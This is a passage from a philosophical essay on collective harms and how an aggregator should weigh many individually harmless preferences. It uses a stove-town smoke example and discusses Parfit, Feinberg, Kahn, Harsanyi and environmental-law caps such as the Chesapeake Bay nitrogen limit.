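The council has the same evidence about all 1,000 households, so if it refuses one fire on these grounds, it has to refuse them all. Nobody has a fire, the residents stay well, and the total is 0. That is much better than −1,000 but worse than the +500 the town could have had.

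Some consequentialists accept results of this kind for individuals. Parfit denied that a moral theory must guarantee the best joint outcome whenever everybody follows it. Hedden likewise gives up the principle that a group always does as well as it can when each member does what they ought to do.

A household may honestly think any number of other fires equally likely, but the council has less excuse for doing so, because it decides the number. If it gives every household the same answer, the number of other fires is either 0 or 999, and the cases in between, on which the calculation depended, cannot arise. Once it has refused everyone, a single fire would do no harm, so its reason for refusing each household disappears.

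### When the council knows roughly how many will burn

Better information about the other fires can change the result completely. In each row below, every number in the range is equally likely.

| Number of other fires | Expected harm, ramp | Expected harm, step |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 999 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 to 549 | 2 | 20 |
| 900 to 999 | 4 | 0 |

The last row has the same problem as before, because it takes all the other fires as given. A council that relied on it for every application in the step version would approve them all, and its accurate forecast would help cause the harm. In that version, a household's restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly 500 others are burning is greater than 1 in 2,000.

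Kagan accepts the equivalent result for chickens. He imagines a caller who proves to him that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. His own purchase would be the sixty-seventh and would not change the butcher's order, so its expected harm is zero. He thinks a consequentialist has no objection to the purchase, setting aside any influence on other shoppers. He adds that shoppers do not normally get such calls. Hedden argues more generally that the more people learn about thresholds and each other's plans, the smaller the expected effect of one act usually becomes, except for those who learn that they are close to a threshold. He thinks that shoppers know too little for this to excuse them, but that voters can often tell from polls and the voting rule that an election won't be close.

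A permit office that has received the applications knows the number, as the shopper does after the phone call, but the office can also change it.

### What the view advises an aggregator to do

A council that follows this view properly judges the applications in turn and takes account of any smoke from elsewhere. It uses probabilities only for things it cannot decide itself, so it does not guess about fires that it controls. With full information, this method gives the best total, +500, in both versions.

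Testing each fire separately also works when the council is unsure where the threshold lies. Suppose that in the step version it knows only that the fire that triggers the harm is between the 401st and the 600th, with each equally likely. The 401st fire then has a 1 in 200 chance of doing 2,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 10 and its benefit is 1, so the council stops at 400. A joint test with the same information would stop there too, because the expected total falls with every fire from the 401st to the 600th and never recovers. If several offices issue permits without telling each other, each is in the same position as the uninformed shopper, so on this view they have a strong reason to share a running count.

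Defenders of this view think it is simpler than assigning responsibility to groups. Kagan points out that we cannot work out what a member should do just from knowing the group's duty. If members inherit that duty, we need a way to resolve conflicts with their own duties, and if they do not, nobody has been given a reason to act differently. He also rejects dividing the total harm into equal shares. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each with five lives, which would seem to justify the fifth in joining the others even if he could have saved a different person by himself. Parfit thought that shares are acceptable only when they match marginal effects, and that we can define a group only by the effects of its members' individual acts, so the appeal to groups adds nothing.

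As Vance (2025) notes, Parfit suggested in 1984 that an appeal to groups might be better because it was less controversial, and in 1988 he still thought it might help people in practice to take small effects seriously. For example, a driver in Los Angeles who neglects a faulty exhaust may feel little about its effect on any one person. It may help him to remember that he and the other drivers together may be killing people whose lungs cannot stand so much pollution.

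Testing each preference separately loses much of its simplicity when one body decides for everybody. A shopper can manage with a rough probability, but a council judging fires one at a time has to know how harm changes as their number grows, and a joint test needs the same information. Judging one at a time can also lead the council to stop before it reaches the highest total. Suppose the town had 5,000 households and the same 200 residents with lung disease. In the step version, the council would still stop at 500 fires, with a total of +500, because the next fire would add 2,000 units of harm and only 1 of benefit. Allowing all 5,000 fires would do the same 2,000 units of harm but give a total of +3,000. A harm test would forbid that outcome anyway, but a council that cared only about the total would never find it by considering one more fire at a time.

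## The view that the group of preferences must be judged together

A council that needs to know how harm grows with the total number of fires may do better to judge the fires together from the start. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended a principle of this kind, though he changed his mind in 1988. He called it the second mistake in moral mathematics to assume that, if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter. He held that an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm other people. He thought that people who reject consequentialism should accept this too.

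In Parfit's sense, an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. If two gunmen shoot the same man, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither gunman harms him in this sense. Judging only single acts would therefore imply that neither did wrong, which Parfit called absurd. Under his principle, both acted wrongly, because the man would have lived if neither had fired.

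Under this principle, not everyone involved in a death acts wrongly. Suppose X tricks someone into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y then kills the victim painlessly before the poison works. If Y would have killed the victim anyway, X and Y together harm him and both act wrongly. But suppose Y acts only because the victim is already dying, and the killing is an unavoidable side effect of saving somebody else's life. Parfit thought Y then acts as he ought to and X is the real murderer, because Y would not have killed anyone if X had not poisoned the victim.

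The principle also explains why the harmless torturers act wrongly. Their thousand presses together leave each victim in severe pain, so each press belongs to a harmful set even if it does no harm by itself. This explanation works whether or not pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing.

Parfit, as quoted in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation* (Petersson 2004), thought it was not enough to ask "Will my act harm other people?" He thought one should also ask whether the act will be one of a set of acts that together harm them. Applying the first question to preferences means judging each one singly, and applying the second means judging them as a group. If all 1,000 households in the step version of the stove town light fires, the answer for each household is no to the first question and yes to the second.

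### What connects an act to the harm

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that the second mistake is not a mistake, because an act's effects can only be the effects of that act. Ben Eggleston defended Parfit's principle but thought it implied that mere participation matters, so that what a group does can count against a member's act regardless of what the act itself causes.

Petersson thinks there is a third possibility, that an act can be causally connected to a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. Each gunman's shot starts a process that will kill the victim unless the other shot does so first. Petersson calls this a tendency, as when ice is tending to break under a skater. On his reading, people who make the second mistake overlook these causal connections. He claims only that someone who agrees with Parfit that it is a mistake need not give any weight to mere participation,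 not that Parfit was right.

His example of the Newfoundland cod shows why the connection matters. The stock collapsed, and perhaps it would have collapsed just as fast if any one crew had stayed in port. A crew belongs to the harmful set because it caught cod, even if the crews didn't share a union or agree on anything. Similarly, a household in the stove town belongs to the set because its stove would add smoke to the air, even if it has never met the other households.

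The philosopher Julia Nefsky also separates contributing from making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards electing Hillary Clinton, although she doesn't think it will change the result. Nefsky thinks the voter gets something important right. In Nefsky's view, a person can help bring about an outcome, and the help need not be superfluous, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

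Kahn applies Nefsky's account to harm. On this account, people have a reason to hold back if their act could be part of what causes the harm, and if the harm might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. The outcome must still be "up in the air". A walker may explore a fragile wilderness if she knows that the thousands of others who could destroy it are staying away, or if its destruction is already inevitable. While the outcome is uncertain, she has a reason to stay away even if her own absence would probably change nothing.

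Critics doubt that this kind of help gives anyone a reason to act. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that the account fails three conditions Nefsky herself set for a successful solution. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that it gives the wrong results in some cases. He adds that if people have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

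Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, proposes that an act can make an outcome more secure, which roughly means bringing it closer to happening or moving it further from not happening. In the step version, with 700 fires burning, 200 households would have to put theirs out before the residents recovered. One more fire raises that number to 201, which makes the harm harder to undo even though the residents feel no worse.

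### Contributing without meaning harm

The gunmen and torturers mean to hurt people, so they are poor models for households that want to be warm. Chad Vance's version of a case from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong is closer. In the original, four people are pushing a car off a cliff with an innocent person trapped inside. Three would be enough, but a fifth person decides to help. Sinnott-Armstrong thought this helper acts wrongly because he intends the harm. In Vance's version, from *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, the people pushing the car want only some light exercise, though they know the person inside will die. A passing jogger sees that they will succeed without her and joins in for the exercise. Vance thinks she clearly acts wrongly, although she neither intends the death nor makes it more likely.

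He concludes that an act is wrong, unless something outweighs the objection, when it meets four conditions:

1. It makes the person a member of a group whose acts together cause harm.
2. The harm is severe.
3. The person intends the harm or at least foresees it.
4. Holding back would not cost the person very much.

If 1,000 fires burn in the stove town, each resident loses 10 units of well-being, and a household could avoid contributing by giving up 1 unit. Once the council publishes a forecast, the households can foresee the harm. Vance's principle would then count against each fire, though it might allow an exception for a household that has no other heating.

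Sinnott-Armstrong thinks principles of this kind condemn too much. In his example, everyone in an airport is talking loudly, and some passengers miss their flights because they can't hear the announcements. One person says loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't think this is immoral, since the remark harms nobody by itself and the noise would continue without it.

Vance replies by adding details. Staff are trying to page a passenger who is carrying a kidney for a transplant. They have handed out leaflets warning that the noise will probably cause harm, and the speaker has read one. The passenger misses her flight and the patient dies. Vance thinks the remark is then wrong, and that the objection to it weakens as the harm becomes less serious or less certain. This makes the principle less sweeping, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that adding one more voice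 is excusable when the noise is certain anyway, even if a life is at stake.

Barry and Øverland take that kind of scepticism seriously in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*. In their example, Robinson lives on an island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the water, which rises and drowns Robinson, though he would have drowned even without Tom's waste. A sceptic can say that Tom does nothing wrong, and that people may condemn him only because they associate shovelling with drowning or doubt that anyone could be sure his waste made no difference.

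Barry and Øverland raise a difficulty for this view, though they don't claim to refute it. Suppose someone could still save Robinson by imposing a significant burden on each of the 51. It seems fair to ask more of them than of a bystander who put nothing in the lake. A sceptic has to deny this or explain why Tom should bear the extra burden if he had no duty to avoid contributing. The stove town's council faces a similar choice when it burdens the households to protect the residents. If contributors may have to bear more than bystanders, the council has a reason to treat a wish for a wood fire differently from a wish for an electric heater.

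Vance also suggests that people have some duty to cultivate desires that contribute less to collective harms. If enough households came to prefer heaters, the problem would disappear. Until then, the council has to decide how to handle their current wishes.

### Organising instead of holding back

Kahn thinks asking each person to hold back is at best a temporary solution. She calls a harm essentially aggregative when many uncoordinated acts produce an outcome worse than the sum of the wrongful harm we can attribute to each act. One of her examples is gentrification, where many affluent newcomers may price poorer residents out of a district even though no single newcomer does.

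A rule against every kind of act that sometimes contributes to such harms would stop any affluent person from buying or renting a home in a working-class district. Kahn thinks people could reasonably reject such a broad ban if a less restrictive rule would protect the residents just as well. Under Nefsky's narrower condition, people would have to hold back only when harm is likely and still avoidable. But this may require large sacrifices from people who have no assurance that enough others will do the same.

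Kahn therefore argues that people have a duty to organise by working with others to create or reform institutions that can prevent the harm reliably and share the burden fairly. This might mean joining a party, petitioning a government or founding a new organisation. If serious harm is imminent, people should also avoid contributing to it until an institution is ready. Once the institution is working, they should do what it requires and monitor it.

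Kahn gives three reasons for preferring an authority to separate acts of restraint. An authority can use a more complex plan, which may achieve more and spread the burdens more fairly. More people will comply, because some accept its right to decide, some fear penalties, and all can be more confident that others will comply. An authority can also settle who should do what when several arrangements would work, which the stove town's households cannot do by acting alone. Kahn acknowledges that governments can abuse their power, so she wants any such institution to be accountable.

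If the households follow her advice, they will set up something like a permit office. Unlike any single household, the office can decide about all the fires at once.

### An aggregator sets the background

The strongest argument for a joint test draws on Parfit's distinction between what I should do and what we should do. A household has to take its neighbours' fires as given, but an office that controls every permit does not, because the other 999 fires burn only if it allows them. If it approves the thousandth fire because the other 999 would do the damage anyway, it is using its own approvals as an excuse. It should instead compare the possible sets of fires by the total harm and enjoyment each would produce. This argument doesn't depend on whether any household would act wrongly by lighting a fire.

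Choosing for everyone can also produce outcomes that separate people can't safely aim for. In one of Parfit's examples, two rescuers who cannot communicate must each choose A, B or C. They save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and nobody if their choices differ. Each should choose A because it is the only option that stands out, whereas neither rescuer can tell which of B and C the other would pick. A dispatcher who controlled both rescuers would send them both to B or both to C and save ten people.

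The dispatcher's position also removes a difficulty that Petersson finds in Parfit's principle. Whether the gunmen's two shots together harmed the victim depends on what would have happened if that pair of shots had not occurred. Neither man might have fired, or one might still have fired and the victim would still have died. Petersson thinks it is arbitrary to assume that neither would have fired. The permit office can avoid the problem by comparing the options it has.

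The office also easily meets Nefsky's condition. On her account, a household that is certain the harm will happen may have no reason to hold back, but for the office the outcome remains open until it issues the permits.

Someone who prefers to count single effects can reply that the office would also stop at 500 fires if it judged them in turn. That is true, but judging in turn is a way of building a set. It works well in the stove town, but in Kahn's case of the three chemicals an office using it can turn away too many people. Someone can tell that this has happened only by comparing the resulting set with others.

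### When the aggregator controls only some of the choices

The argument weakens if other people or systems also make some of the choices. Suppose the council controls some of the town's 1,000 fires, and the other households will all light theirs whatever the council does. The table shows the best the council can do, with totals for the whole town.

| Fires the council controls | Ramp: fires it should allow | Ramp: total | Step: fires it should allow | Step: total |
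|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 500 | +500 | 500 | +500 |
| 500 | 0 | +500 | 0 | +500 |
| 400 | 0 | +200 | 400 | −1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | −997 | 1 | −1,000 |

In the step version, a council that controls 500 fires can protect the residents by refusing them all. If it controls only 499, the other 501 are enough to do the damage, so the council's fires together add no harm and all pass the joint test. When the council controls only one fire, the joint test is the same as a one-at-a-time test against the fires that are actually burning.

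A council with 400 fires would be wrong to act as though it controlled all 1,000. It might reason that the town should have half as many fires, and so allow 200 of its own. In the step version, its households would lose 200 units of enjoyment and nobody would benefit. In the ramp version, the 200 fires it allowed would add 800 units of harm and 200 of enjoyment. Parfit warned that ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous.

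Suppose three offices control 400, 300 and 300 fires, and each is certain that the others will approve every application. In the step version, no office can protect the residents alone, but any two could protect them together. The offices are in the same position as the households were before the households had a council. Kahn's reasons for organising apply to the offices too, and an agreement among them would restore the control that the argument for a joint test assumes.

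An aggregator that serves people at different times must also treat its past decisions as fixed, while its future ones are still open. In another version of Barry and Øverland's story, Robinson has already drowned when Tom shovels his waste into the lake, and Barry and Øverland find it hard to see what reason Tom has to refrain. In Parfit's similar example about help, a cart carrying water to thirsty men is already full, so pouring in another pint only makes a pint overflow. If the harm in the stove town were permanent and had already happened, refusing further fires would help nobody, even if the council had caused the harm by issuing too many permits earlier.

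A joint test can also repeat the one-at-a-time error if it judges batches separately. Suppose applications arrive on three days in batches of 400, 400 and 200, and no batch is large enough to do harm by itself. A council that tests each batch as a whole but ignores the fires it has already allowed will approve all 1,000, so it needs to keep a running count.

Even with a count, the council may have to guess who will apply later. Suppose each early applicant would gain 1 unit from a fire, but 100 people who may apply next week would gain 3 units each. If the council gives all 500 places to early applicants, the total is 500. If it reserves 100 places, the total is 700 if the later applicants come, and 400 if they don't and the places can't be offered to anyone else by then. Reserving the places gives a higher expected total only if the chance that the later applicants come is above one in three.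 A joint test made over time therefore depends partly on forecasts, even when one council controls every permit.

### Judging outcomes without blaming a group

A common objection to judging preferences together is that a group of strangers is not an agent. The 1,000 households have no shared plan and no way to make joint decisions, so it may seem odd to hold them responsible as a group. Parfit himself held that only individuals deserve blame, and that a group makes no decision beyond those of its members.

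Philosophers who write about climate change have tried to extend responsibility to unorganised groups. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, follows Elizabeth Cripps in treating the world's greenhouse gas emitters as weakly collectively responsible. Cripps thinks the emitters have a collective duty to end the harm, which gives each of them a duty to help organise a group that can do so. Placani argues instead that each has a more direct duty to reduce emissions.

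The council doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it is choosing among outcomes. It needs to know how much harm a set of fires would do, which depends on how the smoke would affect people's lungs. Petersson gives an example without agents. Someone eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, and either would have killed him at the same moment. Neither makes a difference given the other, but both are bad for him. A doctor who could treat both would have good reason to do so, though treating only one would be useless, and she can see this without holding anything responsible.

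Even in the draft in which he stopped appealing to groups, Parfit accepted that something can be true of people together without being true of each of them, as when people who are each weak are strong together. He also corrected his 1984 suggestion about the gunmen. He now thought that, judged by the facts alone, the two had acted wrongly together although neither had done so individually, and that whether each deserved blame was a separate question.

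## Feinberg's view that the total should be capped and shared out

A council may know how much harm a set of fires would do and still not know what to tell a particular household. In a chapter of *Harm to Others* on how to impute harms fairly, Feinberg proposed settling the total allowed first and then giving people shares of it.

### Licensing a share of the total

Feinberg rejected both a blanket ban and blanket permission. A ban, as he had noted in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, stops harmless and useful acts along with the rest. In the stove town, households would needlessly lose 500 units of enjoyment. Blanket permission lets the smoke build up until the residents are ill. The legislature therefore has to decide how much of the activity is tolerable and license people to do a share of it. The stove town's council would set a cap of 500 fires and issue 500 permits.

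These stove permits only limit the number of stoves, whereas gun licences are meant to separate safe owners from dangerous ones. The 500 households without permits are no more dangerous than the 500 with them.

The scheme also changes what counts as doing wrong. Before it exists, nobody can say which of the 1,000 households has gone too far, but afterwards a household does wrong by exceeding its share. Suppose 100 permit-holders are away for a week and a household without a permit lights its stove. Only 401 fires are burning and the smoke harms nobody, but the household has still broken the rule. The council can reply that if all 500 households without permits did the same, 900 fires would burn.

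A tolerable total is easy to set in the stove town because the first 500 fires are harmless. It is harder to set for real wood smoke, which contains the fine particles known as PM2.5. *Liberty, Harm, and Health* (Meylan-Stevenson 2025), a thesis on air pollution policy, points out that some pollutants, including PM2.5, are harmful at any level. Others, such as nitrogen dioxide, do harm only when people's combined emissions cross a safe threshold.

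If the harm starts with the first fire, no cap above zero is harmless, and a strict harm test would allow no fires. Suppose that n fires did n²/1,000 units of harm. Enjoyment minus harm would still be highest at 500 fires, which would bring 500 units of enjoyment and do 250 units of harm. A council that set its cap there would have decided that residents should bear 250 units of harm for the sake of their neighbours' enjoyment. The harm principle gives the council a reason to limit the fires, but to choose the number it also needs a view about fairness and about how much harm to accept for the enjoyment gained.

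### Stopping someone whose act harms nobody

Feinberg's remedy allows the state to stop a person whose own act would have harmed no one. Whether this departs from the harm principle depends on how the principle is worded. In *Harm Principles*, Edwards distinguishes act-centred principles, which concern whether the forbidden conduct is harmful, from instrumental principles, which concern whether forbidding it will prevent harm. Feinberg's official formulation is instrumental, since under it a criminal law has a reason in its favour if it will probably reduce harm to people other than the person it restrains.

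Each kind of principle can support a ban that the other does not. Banning a harmful activity may prevent no harm if less scrupulous people then take it over, and a ban on harmless acts may prevent a good deal. Edwards's example is the English offence of battery, which covers unwanted touching outside ordinary expectations, even when it harms nobody. If the law allowed the harmless cases, more people would touch others believing it harmless, and some would misjudge it or start a fight.

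An instrumental principle supports the cap only if the council applies it to the whole rule rather than to each order separately. Suppose 700 fires are burning in the step version. Ordering one of them put out would prevent no harm, so the principle gives no reason to issue that order. A rule limiting the town to 500 fires would prevent 2,000 units of harm. If the council judged each order separately by whether it would prevent harm, it would repeat the error of judging each fire separately.

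Edwards sketches two arguments for having a harm principle, without defending either. The first is that the state may coerce people only when disobedience would give somebody else a grievance, and that only harm, or the risk of it, does so. The household that lit the 401st fire could say that it had given nobody a grievance. The second is that, because criminal law does damage, only preventing harm can justify using it. Punishment can ruin careers and families, and fear of prosecution puts people off lawful activities that resemble the forbidden one. This second argument supports a cap, provided the cap prevents enough harm to be worth enforcing.

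In 1993, Kernohan described the problem as a choice between two readings of the harm principle. On the individualistic reading, the state may interfere with someone only if that person's own conduct causes harm. Meylan-Stevenson reports that Kernohan thought this reading suited legal systems that assign blame to one person at a time. But under it, the state has no reason to restrict a driver whose exhaust would be harmless by itself. On the accumulative reading, the state may interfere if the act "is part of an accumulative activity which brings about harm to others".

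The accumulative reading lets the council regulate every household when 1,000 fires are burning. It less clearly covers the 401st fire, because 401 fires harm nobody, so that fire isn't part of a harmful activity. Feinberg's instrumental wording does cover it, because the council needs a rule that households will follow without counting chimneys every night.

A third reading, from the philosopher David Lyons, goes further and lets the state interfere with someone whenever doing so would prevent harm, even if that person has no connection with the harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* notes that this would allow the state to enforce duties to rescue. Meylan-Stevenson prefers this reading, partly because it explains why a court may compel a witness to testify. The reading would also let a government order the owners of large buildings to plant greenery that filters the air. In the stove town,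 the council could make households with electric heaters help pay for chimney filters.

That is a great deal of power for a principle meant to protect liberty to give the state. Meylan-Stevenson replies that the principle still rules out coercion on moralistic, religious or purely paternalistic grounds, and that permission to interfere is only the first stage. At the second, the state has to show that the benefits justify the costs, and questions of fairness arise, such as whether polluters should pay more than others.

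### Why rights against polluters are not enough

A resident with lung disease might want a right to clean air rather than rely on a council's judgement about how much total pollution is tolerable. Kernohan argued in 1995 that such a right cannot solve the problem, and he considered the main theories of rights. In the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's will theory, someone with a right controls another person's duty and can insist on it or waive it. In the interest theories of Lyons and Raz, a right protects an interest important enough to put other people under a duty.

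In the stove town, for example, a resident might claim a right against one household, but that household can answer that its fire alone does her no harm, and every other household can say the same. She also cannot waive the right by herself, because all 200 residents breathe the same air, and releasing the households from their duty would expose the other 199.

A cap avoids both problems because the council has to show only that the total damages people's interests, without matching a household to a victim. Kernohan also thought regulators should look at the total. Once the cap exists, a resident may well have a right to have the council enforce it, but that right depends on the cap and so cannot explain why the council should have set one.

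### What a fair share asks of people

Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, argues that it is no longer easy to avoid harming others once ordinary consumption counts as contributing to harm. People usually think they have met the main requirements if they don't kill, rob or assault anyone. But heating a house, flying to a conference and taking a plastic bag all add to environmental damage, and a mobile phone may contain coltan that helps to pay for a war. Someone who wanted to avoid all such contributions would have to investigate nearly everything they bought.

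Lichtenberg argues that duties not to harm can be just as demanding as duties to help strangers. She is replying to the many philosophers who have held that duties to help must be limited because they would otherwise take over people's lives, while duties not to harm can be strict because they are easy to obey. She thinks that if the burden on the person matters to one kind of duty, it should matter equally to the other, but she doesn't conclude that people may ignore duties not to harm.

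She suggests that people might owe a fair share of harm avoidance. An American could aim for the level of carbon emissions that would be sustainable if everyone in the country emitted the same amount. The equivalent in the stove town is one fire per household every other night. But households that work this out separately may all choose the same nights, with 1,000 fires on Monday and none on Tuesday, so they also need a rota.

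They also need other people to comply. Lichtenberg asks whether people should do more than their share to make up for those who do less, but leaves the question open. In the step version, doing more wouldn't help if 600 households burned wood every night, because those fires alone would make the residents ill.

Lichtenberg advises making restraint easier by making it collective. When San Francisco banned plastic bags from supermarkets and chain pharmacies, shoppers no longer had to find out whether the bags did harm or resist the habit of taking one. Shared restraint can also remove a social penalty, since a small car does not lower anybody's standing if large ones have gone out of fashion. A permit scheme would likewise spare the stove town's households from estimating how many neighbours will light fires, though a household without a permit would still lose its fire.

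### Joint tests and caps in environmental law

Lawmakers have used both joint tests and caps for decades. The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of sites for threatened species and habitats. Under Article 6(3), an authority must assess any plan or project that is likely to affect a site significantly, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". It may normally approve the project only if it is sure that the project will not harm the site. A project of overriding public interest that has no alternative may still go ahead, but the government must then compensate for the damage.

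A Dutch scheme shows how such a test can go wrong. Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry was damaging protected heaths and bogs. From 2015, the government allowed the smallest new sources without a permit and shared out an allowance among larger ones, relying partly on reductions it expected to make later. The Council of State struck the scheme down in 2019 because European law did not let authorities count on uncertain future benefits. The stove town's council would be doing much the same if it issued 700 permits in the hope that better filters would arrive by winter.

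In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but does not require them to reject harmful ones. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever was responsible for them. According to the regulations, damage can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The first Trump administration removed the requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

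The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which had written these regulations, withdrew all of them effective April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. It advised agencies that the Act requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not those effects are labeled cumulative. The Supreme Court also ruled in May 2025 that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, which bears on which activities should be grouped together. An agency may therefore still have to examine a foreseeable combined effect, but it does so under its own procedures, and no government-wide regulation requires it to add the effects up.

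Those changes did not affect pollution limits for rivers, because those limits rest on a different statute, the Clean Water Act. Where a body of water remains too polluted, the Act requires a total maximum daily load, which is the largest amount of a given pollutant that the water can receive and still meet its quality standards. Regulators divide this total among sources that need permits, such as sewage plants, and sources that mostly don't, such as fields, and keep a margin of safety for what they don't know.

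The Environmental Protection Agency set one of the largest of these limits in December 2010, for Chesapeake Bay on the east coast. Nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae in the bay, and the algae use up the water's oxygen as they rot. The agency used computer models to find how much pollution the bay could take and still have enough oxygen for fish and shellfish. For nitrogen, the limit was 201.63 million pounds a year. The agency set aside 15.70 million pounds for nitrogen that falls from the air directly onto tidal water, and divided the other 185.93 million among six states and the District of Columbia.

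| Jurisdiction | Nitrogen allowed (million pounds a year) |
|---|---:|
| Pennsylvania | 73.93 |
| Virginia | 53.42 |
| Maryland | 39.09 |
| New York | 8.77 |
| West Virginia | 5.45 |
| Delaware | 2.95 |
| District of Columbia | 2.32 |
| Total | 185.93 |

This total was about a quarter less than the amount then reaching the bay. The states and the agency divided each share again, by river basin and type of source, down to separate limits for the larger sewage plants. A plant that would do the bay no harm on its own must still keep to its limit. Fires in the stove town all count the same, but a pound of nitrogen from one river can do more damage to the bay's oxygen than a pound from another, so the shares also had to allow for where the nitrogen came from.

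Enforcing the shares has been harder than calculating them. The Clean Water Act requires permits for pipes but not for most farm runoff, so the states have had to rely largely on subsidies and their own laws to reduce runoff. They were supposed to have all the necessary measures in place by 2025 but missed that deadline for nitrogen. Like a council that controls only some of the fires, they can end up requiring larger cuts from the sources with permits.

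Runoff is also difficult to trace to a particular field. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, observe that an environmental agency can often measure the total harm from pollution much more easily than each polluter's share. They propose making every polluter liable for all the harm above the best achievable level. Under this rule, nobody in the stove town would owe anything with 500 fires burning. With 501, each household with a fire would owe 4 units in the ramp version and 2,000 in the step version, for an enjoyment worth 1. The threat might keep the number of fires down without any need for permits, but a household that misjudged its neighbours' plans would face a ruinous bill.

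### Capping fires and discounting wishes

All these schemes limit what people do, whereas a preference filter limits how much their wishes count. Much of Feinberg's remedy still applies. Whoever satisfies many people's preferences can estimate the harm from the whole set, cap the total and decide which preferences to satisfy within it, although how to divide that total is a separate problem. His account of wrongdoing does not apply, because a household can exceed its share by burning wood but not by wanting fires.

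Under a cap, a household's wish still counts for 1 unit even if the council refuses it this winter. The council records the refusal as a loss, which it might make up for with a cheap heater or a permit next year. If the council had instead reduced the wish's weight to zero, it would record no loss.

In Goodin's terms, a cap is an output filter because it still counts every preference. His objection that such filters give weight to insulting wishes does not apply here, because acknowledging that their neighbours enjoy a fire does not insult the residents.

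Discounting is also a poor way to reach the right number. Suppose the council chooses the number of fires with the highest total, but gives each household's wish half weight while counting the residents' suffering in full. It would still choose 500, as it would for any weight above 0 and below 4. The discount has no effect because the residents' losses already outweigh the enjoyment from any further fires.

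Suppose instead that the council holds a vote between unlimited fires and none, with one vote for each household and one for each resident with lung disease. The vote is 1,000 to 200 for unlimited fires. If each household's vote counts for half, the result is still 500 to 200 for unlimited fires. If it counts for less than one-fifth, the residents with lung disease win and nobody has a fire. No weighting of the votes can produce 500 fires, because the ballot offers only unlimited fires or none.

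A discount can also do damage in later decisions. Suppose the council has money for one project. Chimney filters would let the other 500 households burn wood without harming anyone, and a footbridge would bring other people 300 units of well-being. At full weight, the filters are worth 500 units, so the council should buy them. But if the council had dealt with the smoke by halving the weight of every wish for a fire, it would value the filters at 250 units and build the bridge, even though the filters would remove the smoke that was the reason for the discount.

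The broader readings of the harm principle are riskier for preferences than for conduct. A filter built on Lyons's reading could discount any wish whose frustration would prevent harm. If trees on an empty plot would clean the town's air, the filter could discount a family's wish to build a house there, even though the house would hurt nobody, no matter how many other houses the town built. A harm test could not discount that wish, even if it counted joint harm, because it can discount a preference only for harm that comes from satisfying it, alone or together with other preferences.

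## The view that no harmless preference should be discounted

Some critics would rather have no filter than one that might discount a harmless wish to build a house. Many utilitarians take this view, arguing that a council that compares whole outcomes will detect the harm anyway, because the people who suffer it have preferences too. Liberals object because they think a person's innocent wish should not lose weight just because other people share it.

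### Counting the residents' losses

In the stove town, the council can give every preference full weight and add up the gains and losses of all 1,200 people. The total is highest at 500 fires in both versions, and the council can find this number without calling anyone's preference harmful.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports this approach. He showed that if society's ranking of risky options obeys the usual rules of consistent choice, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' own utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) relies on this theorem to justify adding up the welfare of everyone affected by an AI system's decisions.

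A council that halves the weight of wishes for fires breaks the second condition. Suppose 499 fires are burning, and the council can give one more household either a fire or a concert ticket. The household values each at 1 unit, and nobody else cares which it gets. Everyone is therefore indifferent, but the council values the fire at 0.5 and prefers the ticket. It would still prefer the ticket if the household valued the ticket at only 0.6, and that choice would leave the household worse off and nobody better off.

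### Would Harsanyi or Goodin exclude a wish for a fire?

Harsanyi argued in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that ethics should count informed preferences, meaning those a person would have after making full use of all the relevant information. In his example, a man with pneumonia asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also set aside spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a taste that someone pretends to have because it is fashionable.

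These tests might exclude a few households' wishes for fires. One household may want a stove only because it wrongly thinks wood is cheaper than electricity, and another may not really like fires at all. But a household that enjoys its fire will usually go on enjoying it after learning about the harm to the residents' lungs. It may feel sorry for them and accept a limit, but its liking for fires is still real and not based on a mistake.

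Harsanyi's exclusion of sadistic preferences does not cover the households either. A sadist gets what he wants only if somebody suffers, but the households would enjoy their fires just as much if chimney filters removed all the smoke. Goodin points out that the exclusion does not shut anyone out of the decision, since everybody has some preferences that count.

Goodin's other grounds for laundering preferences mostly concern conflicts within one person's preferences, such as a craving she wishes she did not have. They do not depend on how many other people want the same thing. His argument from mutual restraint does involve other people, but the households have little to gain from such a bargain, because the residents hurt by the smoke have no comparable pleasure to give up in return. Goodin recognised that a majority may never need anything from some minorities, and he thought only moral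 principle could explain why it tolerates rules that protect them.

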